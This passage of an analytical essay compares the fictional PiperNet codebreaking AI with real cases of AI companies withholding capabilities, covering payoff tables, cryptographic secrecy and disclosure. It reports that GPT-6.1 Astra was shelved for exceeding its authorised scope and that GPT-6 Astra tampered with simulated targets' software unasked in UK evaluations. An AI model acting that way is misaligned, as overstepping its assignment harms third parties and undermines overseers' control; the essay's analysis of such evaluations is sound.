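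Descriptions of what Richard kept also vary. Show Snob says it was the algorithm, Gallaga says Pied Piper's source code, and MEAWW says the only surviving copy of PiperNet. If he kept only his compression algorithm, whoever finds it gets a product that fails in large crowds and can't break encryption. If he also kept the AI but not what it had learned, the finder would have to run the network and wait for it to learn again. A complete copy of the trained system would be dangerous immediately.

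Berg told Entertainment Weekly that the misplaced doomsday device "just seemed like a funny place to end", but Gallaga sees the joke as proof that nobody should trust Richard with a secret or a technology that could destroy the world. Richard's carelessness supports this, and so does his reason for looking for the drive, which Gallaga says was to impress his students and the film crew. Anyone who believes the official story would see it as a souvenir of a famous flop, though Gates might not.

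The drive is also more dangerous after ten years. The founders relied on ridicule to deter other people, and that works only while people remember the rats. The student in the old house doesn't remember them, and she is working on a start-up idea. The A.V. Club suggests that the monster may be ready to emerge into a world that has forgotten the danger.

Richard could have had a sensible reason to keep a copy. If a competitor rebuilt PiperNet, cryptographers could use his copy to study the attack and test their defences. But then he should have encrypted it with AES, which a discrete-logarithm solver doesn't break, and divided the key among the founders.

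The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If the key is 7, Richard can draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give each founder one point on it, such as (1, 10) or (2, 13). A single point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the vertical axis at any height. Two points determine the line, which crosses the axis at 7. With a curve such as y = 7 + 3x + 2x^2, it takes three founders to recover the key. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders. PiperNet couldn't defeat this by learning more mathematics, since one or two points on the curve contain no information about the key. A thief who found the drive in Richard's desk would have only ciphertext.

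### Copies, notes and memories

Richard's claim to have the only surviving copy is hard to believe. Gabe could restore the working code only because the company still had it somewhere. Other copies could have been in backups, on engineers' laptops, at AT&T or on phones from the festival. If there were 20 copies and the founders had a 95 percent chance of finding and deleting each one, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. To get that below 5 percent, they would need a better than 99.7 percent chance of deleting each copy.

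If the calculations from Richard's night of work captured PiperNet's method, they could be as dangerous as its code, because a mathematician could use them to write a new program without ever seeing the network.

The founders also can't delete what they remember. According to The A.V. Club, Richard needed only hours to make the hybrid. It was partly an accident, so he might not be able to repeat it, but he knows the compression algorithm, and Gilfoyle and Dinesh know the AI. Gilfoyle and Dinesh are still business partners and next-door neighbors.

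While arguing about whether to destroy PiperNet, Richard mentions Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, helped by information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at that laboratory.

Morrow wonders whether Monica's job at the National Security Agency means the codebreaking technology isn't dead. Monica was the finance chief and probably couldn't rebuild it herself. But she could tell the agency that a fast solution to the discrete logarithm problem exists, and name the three men most likely to find it again.

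## Withholding a capability under commercial pressure

Within a few days, Pied Piper's founders give up a company worth $8 billion, a contract with AT&T and their reputations. They can do this because they control the code, have to resist the money only briefly, know of no competitor close to the same discovery, and mostly want something else more than they want to be rich. AI companies have also held back models and research, but seldom under such easy conditions. They have usually done so publicly, and at least one may have profited from it.

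### What lets the founders walk away

Richard started PiperNet to protect people's privacy, and a network that can read everyone's messages does the opposite. Gilfoyle has feared AI for years. Jared cares more about Richard than about his shares, and Monica left a firm of her own to join them. Only Dinesh says openly that he would choose the money, and he asks the others to stop him.

The founders' control of the company matters as much as their motives. In the third season, investors replace Richard as chief executive with Jack Barker, a veteran salesman who orders the engineers to build a storage box because his sales team can sell it easily. A chief executive like Barker would probably have launched PiperNet. Even in the finale, the founders' control is more practical than legal. They owe duties to a board and shareholders, but Gilfoyle can change the code without anyone asking what he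 changed.

The founders have to resist temptation for only a few days, and the failed launch then ends it, because nobody can relaunch PiperNet after the rats. A company that postpones a launch has to make the same decision again every month. If it has a 5 percent chance of giving in each month, it has about a 19 percent chance of giving in within four months and about a 71 percent chance within two years.

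Finally, no one else in the episode seems to have a working version of PiperNet. Real AI companies have much smaller leads over their competitors. ABC News reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the gap between American AI companies is seldom more than a few months, and that Chinese models usually trail them by at most six to 12 months.

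### A payoff table for two companies

A simple example shows how much a close competitor changes the decision. Companies A and B can each release a product with a dangerous ability or hold it back. The market for the product is worth 10, which they split equally if both release. If both hold back, each earns 4 from its older products. A company that holds back alone earns nothing, because its customers leave. If either company releases the product, each also loses 2, because attackers can use the new ability against them both.

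| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
| A releases | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by releasing or 4 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing or −2 by holding back. So A does better by releasing whether or not B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 3 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

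Now suppose that both companies care about the public, and count the harm to other people as a further loss of 6 whenever anybody releases. Releasing first is now worth only 2, so neither company wants to do it. But if B releases, the public suffers whatever A does, and A gets −8 by holding back and −3 by releasing. If q is the probability that B releases, A can expect:

- 4(1 − q) − 8q = 4 − 12q from holding back
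- 2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q from releasing

Holding back is better only if q is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. A company with good intentions will therefore still release a dangerous product if it thinks a competitor probably will. (This assumes that a second release does no additional harm. If it does, A should tolerate a higher risk before giving up.)

The founders have stopped counting the money, which makes their decision much easier. If they care only about the harm to the public, releasing gives them −6 for certain and holding back gives them −6q. Holding back is better unless a competitor is certain to release.

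In the original table, a reward of more than 5 for holding back would make that the better choice for a company that does take the money into account, whatever its competitor did. A fine of more than 5 for releasing would have the same effect.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports both rewarding companies for safety and restricting those that neglect it. He describes the reward as a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Instead of a fine, he proposes a law that would let regulators block a company from training or releasing models past certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

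The reward works only if people know about the restraint. Recruits can't admire the founders for destroying PiperNet, because they believe that it failed.

### What AI companies have held back

The table lists the main cases since 2019. They differ in how much each company had to lose.

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | Cost to the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | The full-sized model | February to November 2019 | Small, as OpenAI had no product to sell | Full release |
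| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | A model with strong hacking skills | February to June 2026 | Part of its lead over competitors | Public release with safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | A new flagship model | From September 2026 | A launch planned for October | Release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Codebreaking research (OpenAI) | Use of AI on some mathematics | From November 2026 | Unknown | No reported end |
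| Next Claude model (Anthropic) | The start of training | November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Six weeks or more of progress | Undecided |

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, but withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, about a month before "Exit Event" aired, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

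In August, before OpenAI released its full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had described its method and shown that it worked, so they needed only money and some skill. The Pied Piper founders fear that others will rebuild their system in the same way once they know it works. Withholding the full model delayed its spread by about six months, although the danger turned out to be smaller than OpenAI had feared.

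### Claude Mythos and the four-month wait

By February 2026, Anthropic had trained a much more dangerous model, of the class it calls Mythos. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that safeguards against hacking were not ready, so the company gave access to only a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April without offering it to the general public. In June, with safeguards in place, it released a model of the same class to everyone.

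This resembles the private warning that Pied Piper's founders never consider. The partners could use the dangerous ability to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Amodei says the four months helped many companies get ahead of AI models with strong hacking skills.

An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's blog. Anthropic had to trust the staff and security of every partner, while the founders of Pied Piper keep their secret among five people.

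Amodei wrote on X in October that the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Constantin (2026) adds in *I take responsibility* that he also cited Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under Chinese control. Amodei's estimate of the lead is hard to check, but the lead helps explain why Anthropic was able to wait. A customer who wanted a stronger model in March couldn't easily have bought one elsewhere, so Anthropic was in the part of the payoff table where the competitor cannot yet release.

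### A pledge to pause, with a new exception

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. The policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February, the same month that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

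The payoff table explains this change. A company loses little by pausing alone if it is well ahead, but a lot if it is not. If every company adopted the same rule, only the leader would pause, and only until the next company caught up. The company also has to judge its own lead, and it has a financial reason to underestimate it. The pledge concerned developing new models, so Anthropic could drop it and still keep Mythos from the public.

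Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's later pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." This is too pessimistic if there are only one or two rivals, but the chance that one of them releases grows quickly with their number. If four rivals are each 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent. That is above the 29 percent at which a public-spirited company in the example should stop holding back.

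### GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic had worried mainly about what people would do with Mythos, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model itself might do without permission. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

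PiperNet has both problems. Anyone who controlled it could read private messages, and it learned to do so without anyone asking. Keeping such a system from customers deals with the first problem but only partly with the second, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage inside the company that built it.

OpenAI gave up a launch in a fast-moving market, but it had released a successor by late November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. In *AI #197*, he called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, though he found it a step back in many kinds of usefulness. The shelving therefore delayed OpenAI by about two months, whereas Pied Piper's founders never release anything again.

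### OpenAI's ban on codebreaking questions

The real case closest to "Exit Event" also involves AI that could break encryption. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break encryption. CzechCrunch's *Může AI roztavit internet?* dates his message to 12 November 2026. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

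The ban is narrower than some headlines suggested. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, OpenAI continues some work on cryptography but limits knowledge of it to people who need it for their jobs. Other staff may not ask the models about the subject or use them for their own open-ended research on it. OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

In October, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of the web, and some organisations took their sites offline as attacks increased. Nieuws.nl's *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken* reports Chen's view that a break in encryption could leave the internet even more vulnerable. Replacing an encryption method takes years, whereas a programming error can often be fixed with an emergency update.

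Chen's instruction comes at an earlier stage than anything the founders do. The founders already have a codebreaking machine and must decide whether to release it, while OpenAI's staff are trying not to build one by accident. Their caution is sensible because OpenAI's models are now exceptionally good at mathematics. Metz reports that in early September an unreleased OpenAI system solved a million-dollar problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

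But a company that avoids looking for weaknesses can't warn anyone about them. If a fast attack exists, somebody less careful may find it first. Free Press Journal points out that OpenAI has released models that outsiders can run on their own computers, and that an outsider who found a flaw could report it privately or post it online. Chen's ban doesn't cover these people or OpenAI's competitors. He told staff to avoid lattice cryptography, among other subjects, and Anthropic published its own AI's results on lattices the day the news of his message came out.

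The leak also weakened the ban. OpenAI's research chief evidently considers a breakthrough plausible enough to forbid the search, so other researchers can infer that the search may be worth trying. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. The founders avoid it by giving everyone a false reason for stopping.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next model from November to January or later. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human intentions, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

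Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, also reports that more than 100 technical employees would move from capabilities work to safety projects. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, the company had delayed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model, while smaller-scale research and development continued. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* stresses that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

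The progress lost in six weeks depends on how quickly the company is moving. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's work from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. At double the speed, losing six weeks now means losing as much progress as 12 weeks would have produced a year earlier. Across METR's range, the equivalent is about eight to 18 weeks.

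This delay is a different kind of restraint from withholding Mythos because the model doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic has no finished capability to hide. The delay is also easier to reverse. Amodei says it will continue if safety work is not good enough by January, but Anthropic decides what is good enough.

### Whether announced restraint is publicity

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't confirm the pause happened, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The blog accepts that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In a document dated 26 October, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it had delayed a training run "for more than a month". The document listed the delay among the risks of buying Anthropic's shares, while the essay five weeks later presented it as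 an example of responsible leadership.

The blog also lists warnings that came shortly before or after launches or fundraising. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. It released two more models on 9 November, sold shares to the public on 19 November and published the essay on 30 November. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. Coincidence is a reasonable explanation, because if a company makes a launch or financial announcement once a month, about two-thirds of all dates fall within ten days of one.

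Critics point to the rise in Anthropic's share price as evidence. The shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, as rumours spread that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, put the five-day gain at 36 percent and suggested that publicity alone was enough to revive the stock.

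Anthropic's share price rose $14.57 on 30 November, adding about $194 billion to the company's market value, more than 20 times what Pied Piper was worth before its launch. This estimate assumes roughly 13.3 billion shares, based on the market value of about $1.63 trillion at $122.18 a share that CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives for 3 December.

It is much less clear that investors were rewarding restraint. They could already have read about the training delay in the prospectus. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to some of its widely used share indexes. And the shares were recovering after falling from $83 at the initial sale to as low as $73.85 on 25 November. They kept rising after Anthropic explained that its discovery had no practical effect on current security. finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie im Plus* (2026) reported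 a further gain of 5.84 percent at one point on 1 December.

In "Exit Event", the founders assume that their discovery would ruin everybody, but investors who heard that Anthropic might have made a similar discovery did not rush to sell its shares. Pied Piper might have become more valuable if the truth had come out, at least until people began to lose money to attackers. So the founders are giving up more than the profits from a fast network, and Dinesh is right to doubt himself.

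Anthropic's conduct elsewhere gives critics better evidence. 凤凰网 reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine complaints, including $500 billion in computing deals and quiet changes to safety commitments. He argued that Anthropic's own employees would condemn OpenAI for the same behaviour. A leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had promoted would also have made it hard to stop a dangerous model. Tech Trenches reports that the government would have needed a court order and an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In his November essay, Amodei asks for much stronger powers.

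Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't. He is more worried that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. Amodei acknowledges this tension, saying that the Race to the Top works better for a leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

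Defenders can reply that outsiders have measured the abilities in question. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That test measured general technical skill, not hacking in particular. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, before its release with its hacking safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2 percent of runs, without being asked, it tampered with software used by simulated targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for an older OpenAI model.

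These tests are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the dangers to attract attention. They don't establish why a company held something back, or whether it kept its promise to wait. Evaluators working inside the company could check whether it waited by recording when training starts and which projects use a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit such evaluators, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

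### Why the founders can't take the credit

An AI company can announce that it is holding back a model without revealing much to competitors. Everybody in the industry expected AI to get better at hacking, so competitors learned only that Anthropic had reached that point early. Anthropic could attract safety-minded staff and customers, and it could give defenders access before attackers. Even if the announcement was partly publicity, those defenders still had months to repair their systems.

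Even admitting that they failed the launch on purpose would encourage competitors to copy PiperNet, so the founders have to give up both the profits from a successful launch and the credit for preventing one. They all eventually find other work, but none of them can tell an employer or a customer what they did.

Few companies would accept those terms, though nobody knows how few. We know about Mythos because Anthropic announced it, and about Chen's ban because somebody leaked his message. If a company has abandoned a dangerous discovery and blamed the failure on bad engineering, the public would have no way to distinguish it from an ordinary failed product.

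## What people who found ways to break codes did instead

Cryptographers and intelligence agencies have faced a choice similar to the founders'. Some hid what they had found, some proved they had an attack without revealing it, and others warned the people who could repair the damage. None is known to have ruined a product to hide a discovery. In the best-known cases of complete secrecy, outsiders made the same discovery within two to 16 years.

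### IBM's silence about DES

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government adopted it in 1977, and banks came to rely on it. By 1974 IBM's designers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They made DES resistant to it and didn't explain how. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that IBM kept its design rules secret, after discussions with the National Security Agency, because they would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many other ciphers, and the United States wanted to keep that advantage over other countries.

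In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen bits, then compares the results. Some differences between the two encrypted versions turn up more often than they would in a perfect cipher, where all differences would be equally likely, and the attacker can use the pairs that produce them to work out parts of the key. Gohr's neural networks learned from pairs of messages encrypted this way.

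DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight substitution tables, which replace six bits with four, and the designers chose the tables so that differences between messages would quickly stop following a predictable pattern. The most useful known pattern survives two rounds with a probability of about 1/234. An attack on the full cipher needs it to survive six times in a row, which happens with a probability of (1/234)^6, or about 1 in 2^47. The attacker therefore needs roughly 2^47 chosen messages, about a petabyte of data. If the designers had been careless and the pattern survived two rounds with a probability of 1/20, it would survive six times in a row about once in 64 million pairs of messages, and the attacker would need only about a gigabyte.

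Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 and soon extended it to all 16 rounds of DES. They noticed that DES resisted it unusually well and that small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker. Secrecy had not prevented rediscovery, but IBM and the NSA had a head start of at least 16 years, longer than the roughly 11 years that the staged failure gained in the example of ten rival teams. Their head start probably lasted longer because few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s.

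The silence hurt the cipher's designers. IBM published the tables but not the reasons for them, so critics suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness there, although the designers had made the cipher stronger. People who used other ciphers were worse off. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, evidently without knowing of the attack, and Biham and Shamir later broke its eight-round version.

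Pied Piper's founders couldn't do what IBM did with DES. IBM was still designing the cipher, so it could strengthen it before anyone used it, without having to explain why. A fast solution to the discrete logarithm problem undermines the mathematics of systems that billions of people already use, and quietly changing a table, as IBM did, wouldn't fix them.

### GCHQ's secret public-key encryption

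GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, hid a way of making codes rather than breaking them. In 1970 James Ellis, an employee, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, but he had no practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His method was essentially RSA. The following year his colleague Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie-Hellman.

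Diffie and Hellman published their key exchange in 1976, two years after Williamson found it, and the inventors of RSA announced their system in 1977, four years after Cocks. GCHQ kept its work secret for 27 years, until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The secrecy didn't stop outsiders from making the same discoveries, even though they didn't know GCHQ had anything to hide.

Cocks knew that a solution was possible, because Ellis had proved it. His quick success also owed a lot to his training in number theory, since other people at GCHQ had failed to find a solution for three years. But the founders have reason to fear this kind of idea hazard, where knowing that a solution exists helps someone find it. The comparison has limits, because Ellis's problem was new to Cocks, while mathematicians have worked on discrete logarithms for decades without finding a method like PiperNet's.

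### Google's proof without a method

In spring 2026 researchers at Google found a cheaper way to run Shor's algorithm against 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption, which protects bitcoin and much web traffic. They published the size of the quantum computer it would need but kept back the circuit, meaning the sequence of operations the machine would perform. To show that the circuit existed, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way. (Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, does mention mathematicians in the 1500s who proved that they could solve certain equations by winning public contests.)

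For example, suppose Richard wants to convince Monica that he knows the exponent x for which 5^x = 8 mod 23, without telling her that x is 6.

1. Richard picks a random number, say 3, and sends her 5^3 mod 23, which is 10.
2. Monica tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, she asks for the random number. Richard sends 3, and she checks that 5^3 leaves 10.
4. If it lands tails, she asks for the random number plus x. Richard sends 9, and she checks that 5^9 leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8. Both leave 11.

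If Richard were bluffing, he could prepare for heads or for tails but not for both. Anyone who has both answers, 3 and 9, can subtract one from the other and get 6. So a bluffer fails half the time, and the chance of surviving 20 repetitions with new random numbers is below one in a million. Monica learns nothing about x, because either answer on its own is just a random number. (Richard subtracts 22 from any sum above 21, so that a large answer doesn't give him away. This doesn't affect her check, because 5^22 leaves 1.)

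Google's team had to prove something more complicated. It wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 test inputs, counts the operations and outputs "yes" only if the circuit passes. An ordinary computer can run these tests because the part of the circuit being tested does ordinary arithmetic when given ordinary numbers. The team proved that it had a circuit for which the program outputs "yes". In proofs of this type, the prover encodes a record of the program's run so that one false step would corrupt much of the encoded record. The verifier checks a few random places in it, and the encoding hides everything else.

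One version of the circuit needs at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected quantum bits) and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations. Another needs up to 1,425 logical qubits but 2.1 million of those operations. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that Google had published only a fingerprint of the circuit, which might belong to anything. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, replied that the proof ties the fingerprint to the circuit that passed the tests, and the reader withdrew the objection.

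The program derives its tests from the circuit's fingerprint, so nobody can easily design a circuit to pass tests they already know. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for one input in 1,000 would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. One that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass about 41 percent of the time, but Shor's algorithm can still work with errors that rare.

The proof is convincing, but hiding the circuit may not achieve much. Aaronson doubts it will help for long, since other groups now know a smaller circuit exists and may soon find it. Marcel Tiepelt, in the discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), found the figures unsurprising. A paper from the previous year had given similar figures for RSA, with full details, and he thought Google had probably used similar improvements.

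An earlier case supports Aaronson's doubt. In October 2017 a team of mostly Czech researchers announced that a code library from the chipmaker Infineon produced weak RSA keys, but held back their attack for about two weeks. One of Aaronson's readers recalls that someone else worked out the attack within a week. The team had released a program that tested for weak keys, and outsiders could see from it what pattern to look for.

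### Why cryptographers usually publish

Google's caution reminded Aaronson of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need. They reported the result to the British government instead of publishing it, although physicists had openly published results on nuclear fission only a year earlier.

Cryptographers and security experts whom Aaronson respects told him that they strongly rejected the comparison. They said that their field has decades of experience with this question and that the answer is to publish, even though publication may need to frighten people who still use vulnerable systems.

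Their answer makes sense for Google's result. Nobody has a quantum computer that can run the circuit, and replacements for elliptic curves are already available, so publication would help defenders now and attackers only later. The founders have a better reason for secrecy than Google did, because PiperNet's attack runs on phones that people already own, and in December 2019 nobody had finished a standard for replacing the encryption. Their situation is closer to that of the atomic bomb, which a city in 1940 couldn't install a defence against.

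### Coordinated disclosure and the rumours of November 2026

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and publication. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often gives its maker around 90 days to fix it before publishing. In October 2026, for example, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and the software's developers released a fix before anyone announced the bug. A weakness in an encryption method is harder to handle because thousands of companies use the method and no single maker can fix it.

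Anthropic tried a form of coordinated disclosure with its lattice results. It sent them privately to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and also shared drafts with the US government. At about the same time, lattice researchers met at MIT for a workshop called "Lattice Frontier". Other researchers heard about the finding after the workshop, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

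On 24 November Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors that one or both labs are sitting on Factoring in P". He meant a polynomial-time method for factoring, which could break RSA. He added that he didn't know how much to believe, and later struck out the comment, Tom's Hardware reports. On 27 November he wrote that a theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger any system in use.

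Two days later, 21 cryptographers, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green and Chris Peikert, launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group. They serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and make encryption easier to replace. Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored RSA-896, posted a link to the group's website at about 3:30 a.m. New York time. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Many readers took it as a hint, but Weis insisted that the group was independent and that he was not announcing anything.

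The same day, an organiser of the MIT workshop changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", presumably to quiet the rumours, but the change encouraged them. Elon Musk then replied to a claim that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, saying he had heard this from a few people. The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency began looking into the claim. On Monday 30 November, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published its papers that night, and they had nothing to do with RSA.

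The technical side of the disclosure worked well. Several members of the review group had seen the findings in advance, so they could publish an independent assessment the same day. They advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they also urged AI companies to keep working with cryptographers and to disclose new findings responsibly.

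Communication with everyone else was much worse. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show" because the AI companies stayed silent. He also blamed governments, according to Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken*. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, said publicly before the release that he didn't think the result affected bitcoin. The Block quoted him complaining afterwards, "Why was it up to random folks like me to post assurance". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that some experts told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

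Anthropic could have said on 24 November that its unpublished results didn't threaten RSA, while telling attackers very little. Aaronson's similar statement three days later was a poor substitute, since he didn't speak for the company. One argument for silence is that if a company denies every false rumour, people will treat its first refusal to comment as a confession. A company could avoid this by sending all its codebreaking results to reviewers on fixed dates, so that a delivery wouldn't suggest anything unusual.

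Pied Piper's staged failure is better at preventing rumours like these, because the founders give everyone an explanation for the failed launch and almost nobody looks for another. A private warning without a cover story might have started such rumours within days.

### A discovery the NSA would not describe

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The agency said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption in use today (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice attack (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

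The NSA called the threat significant, but in a joint statement with two other agencies it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". That night OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies urged every organisation to switch as soon as possible. Hindustan Times' *'Do not ignore this'* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something important and couldn't yet give all the details.

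The NSA had also tried to limit who knew about such discoveries, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Weeks earlier, before the rumours began, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the NSA has been using AI to test encryption standards for months and keeps the results secret. The agency and the companies have neither confirmed nor denied the request.

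If the report is right, the NSA wanted AI companies to keep quiet, as it had wanted IBM to half a century earlier. This time it also told people to replace their encryption, so they could protect themselves without knowing what had been found. Unlike the silence about DES, however, the warning alerted every foreign agency that there is something to look for.

Outsiders can also draw conclusions from the advice. The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that are common on websites, in software signatures and in cryptocurrencies. This is weak evidence that the methods are broken, since the agency doesn't currently approve any of them for the networks concerned and didn't claim that anyone had broken them. It also suggested larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. Longer keys would be almost useless against a practical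 polynomial-time factoring method, so the NSA probably didn't know of one, unless it worded its advice to hide that.

### Publishing everything, including the failures

Some researchers publish without private review. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, published a quantum algorithm that he said could solve a central lattice problem in polynomial time. If he had been right, his result would have cast doubt on several new standards that NIST was about to approve. Experts around the world examined the paper and found an error after eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024).

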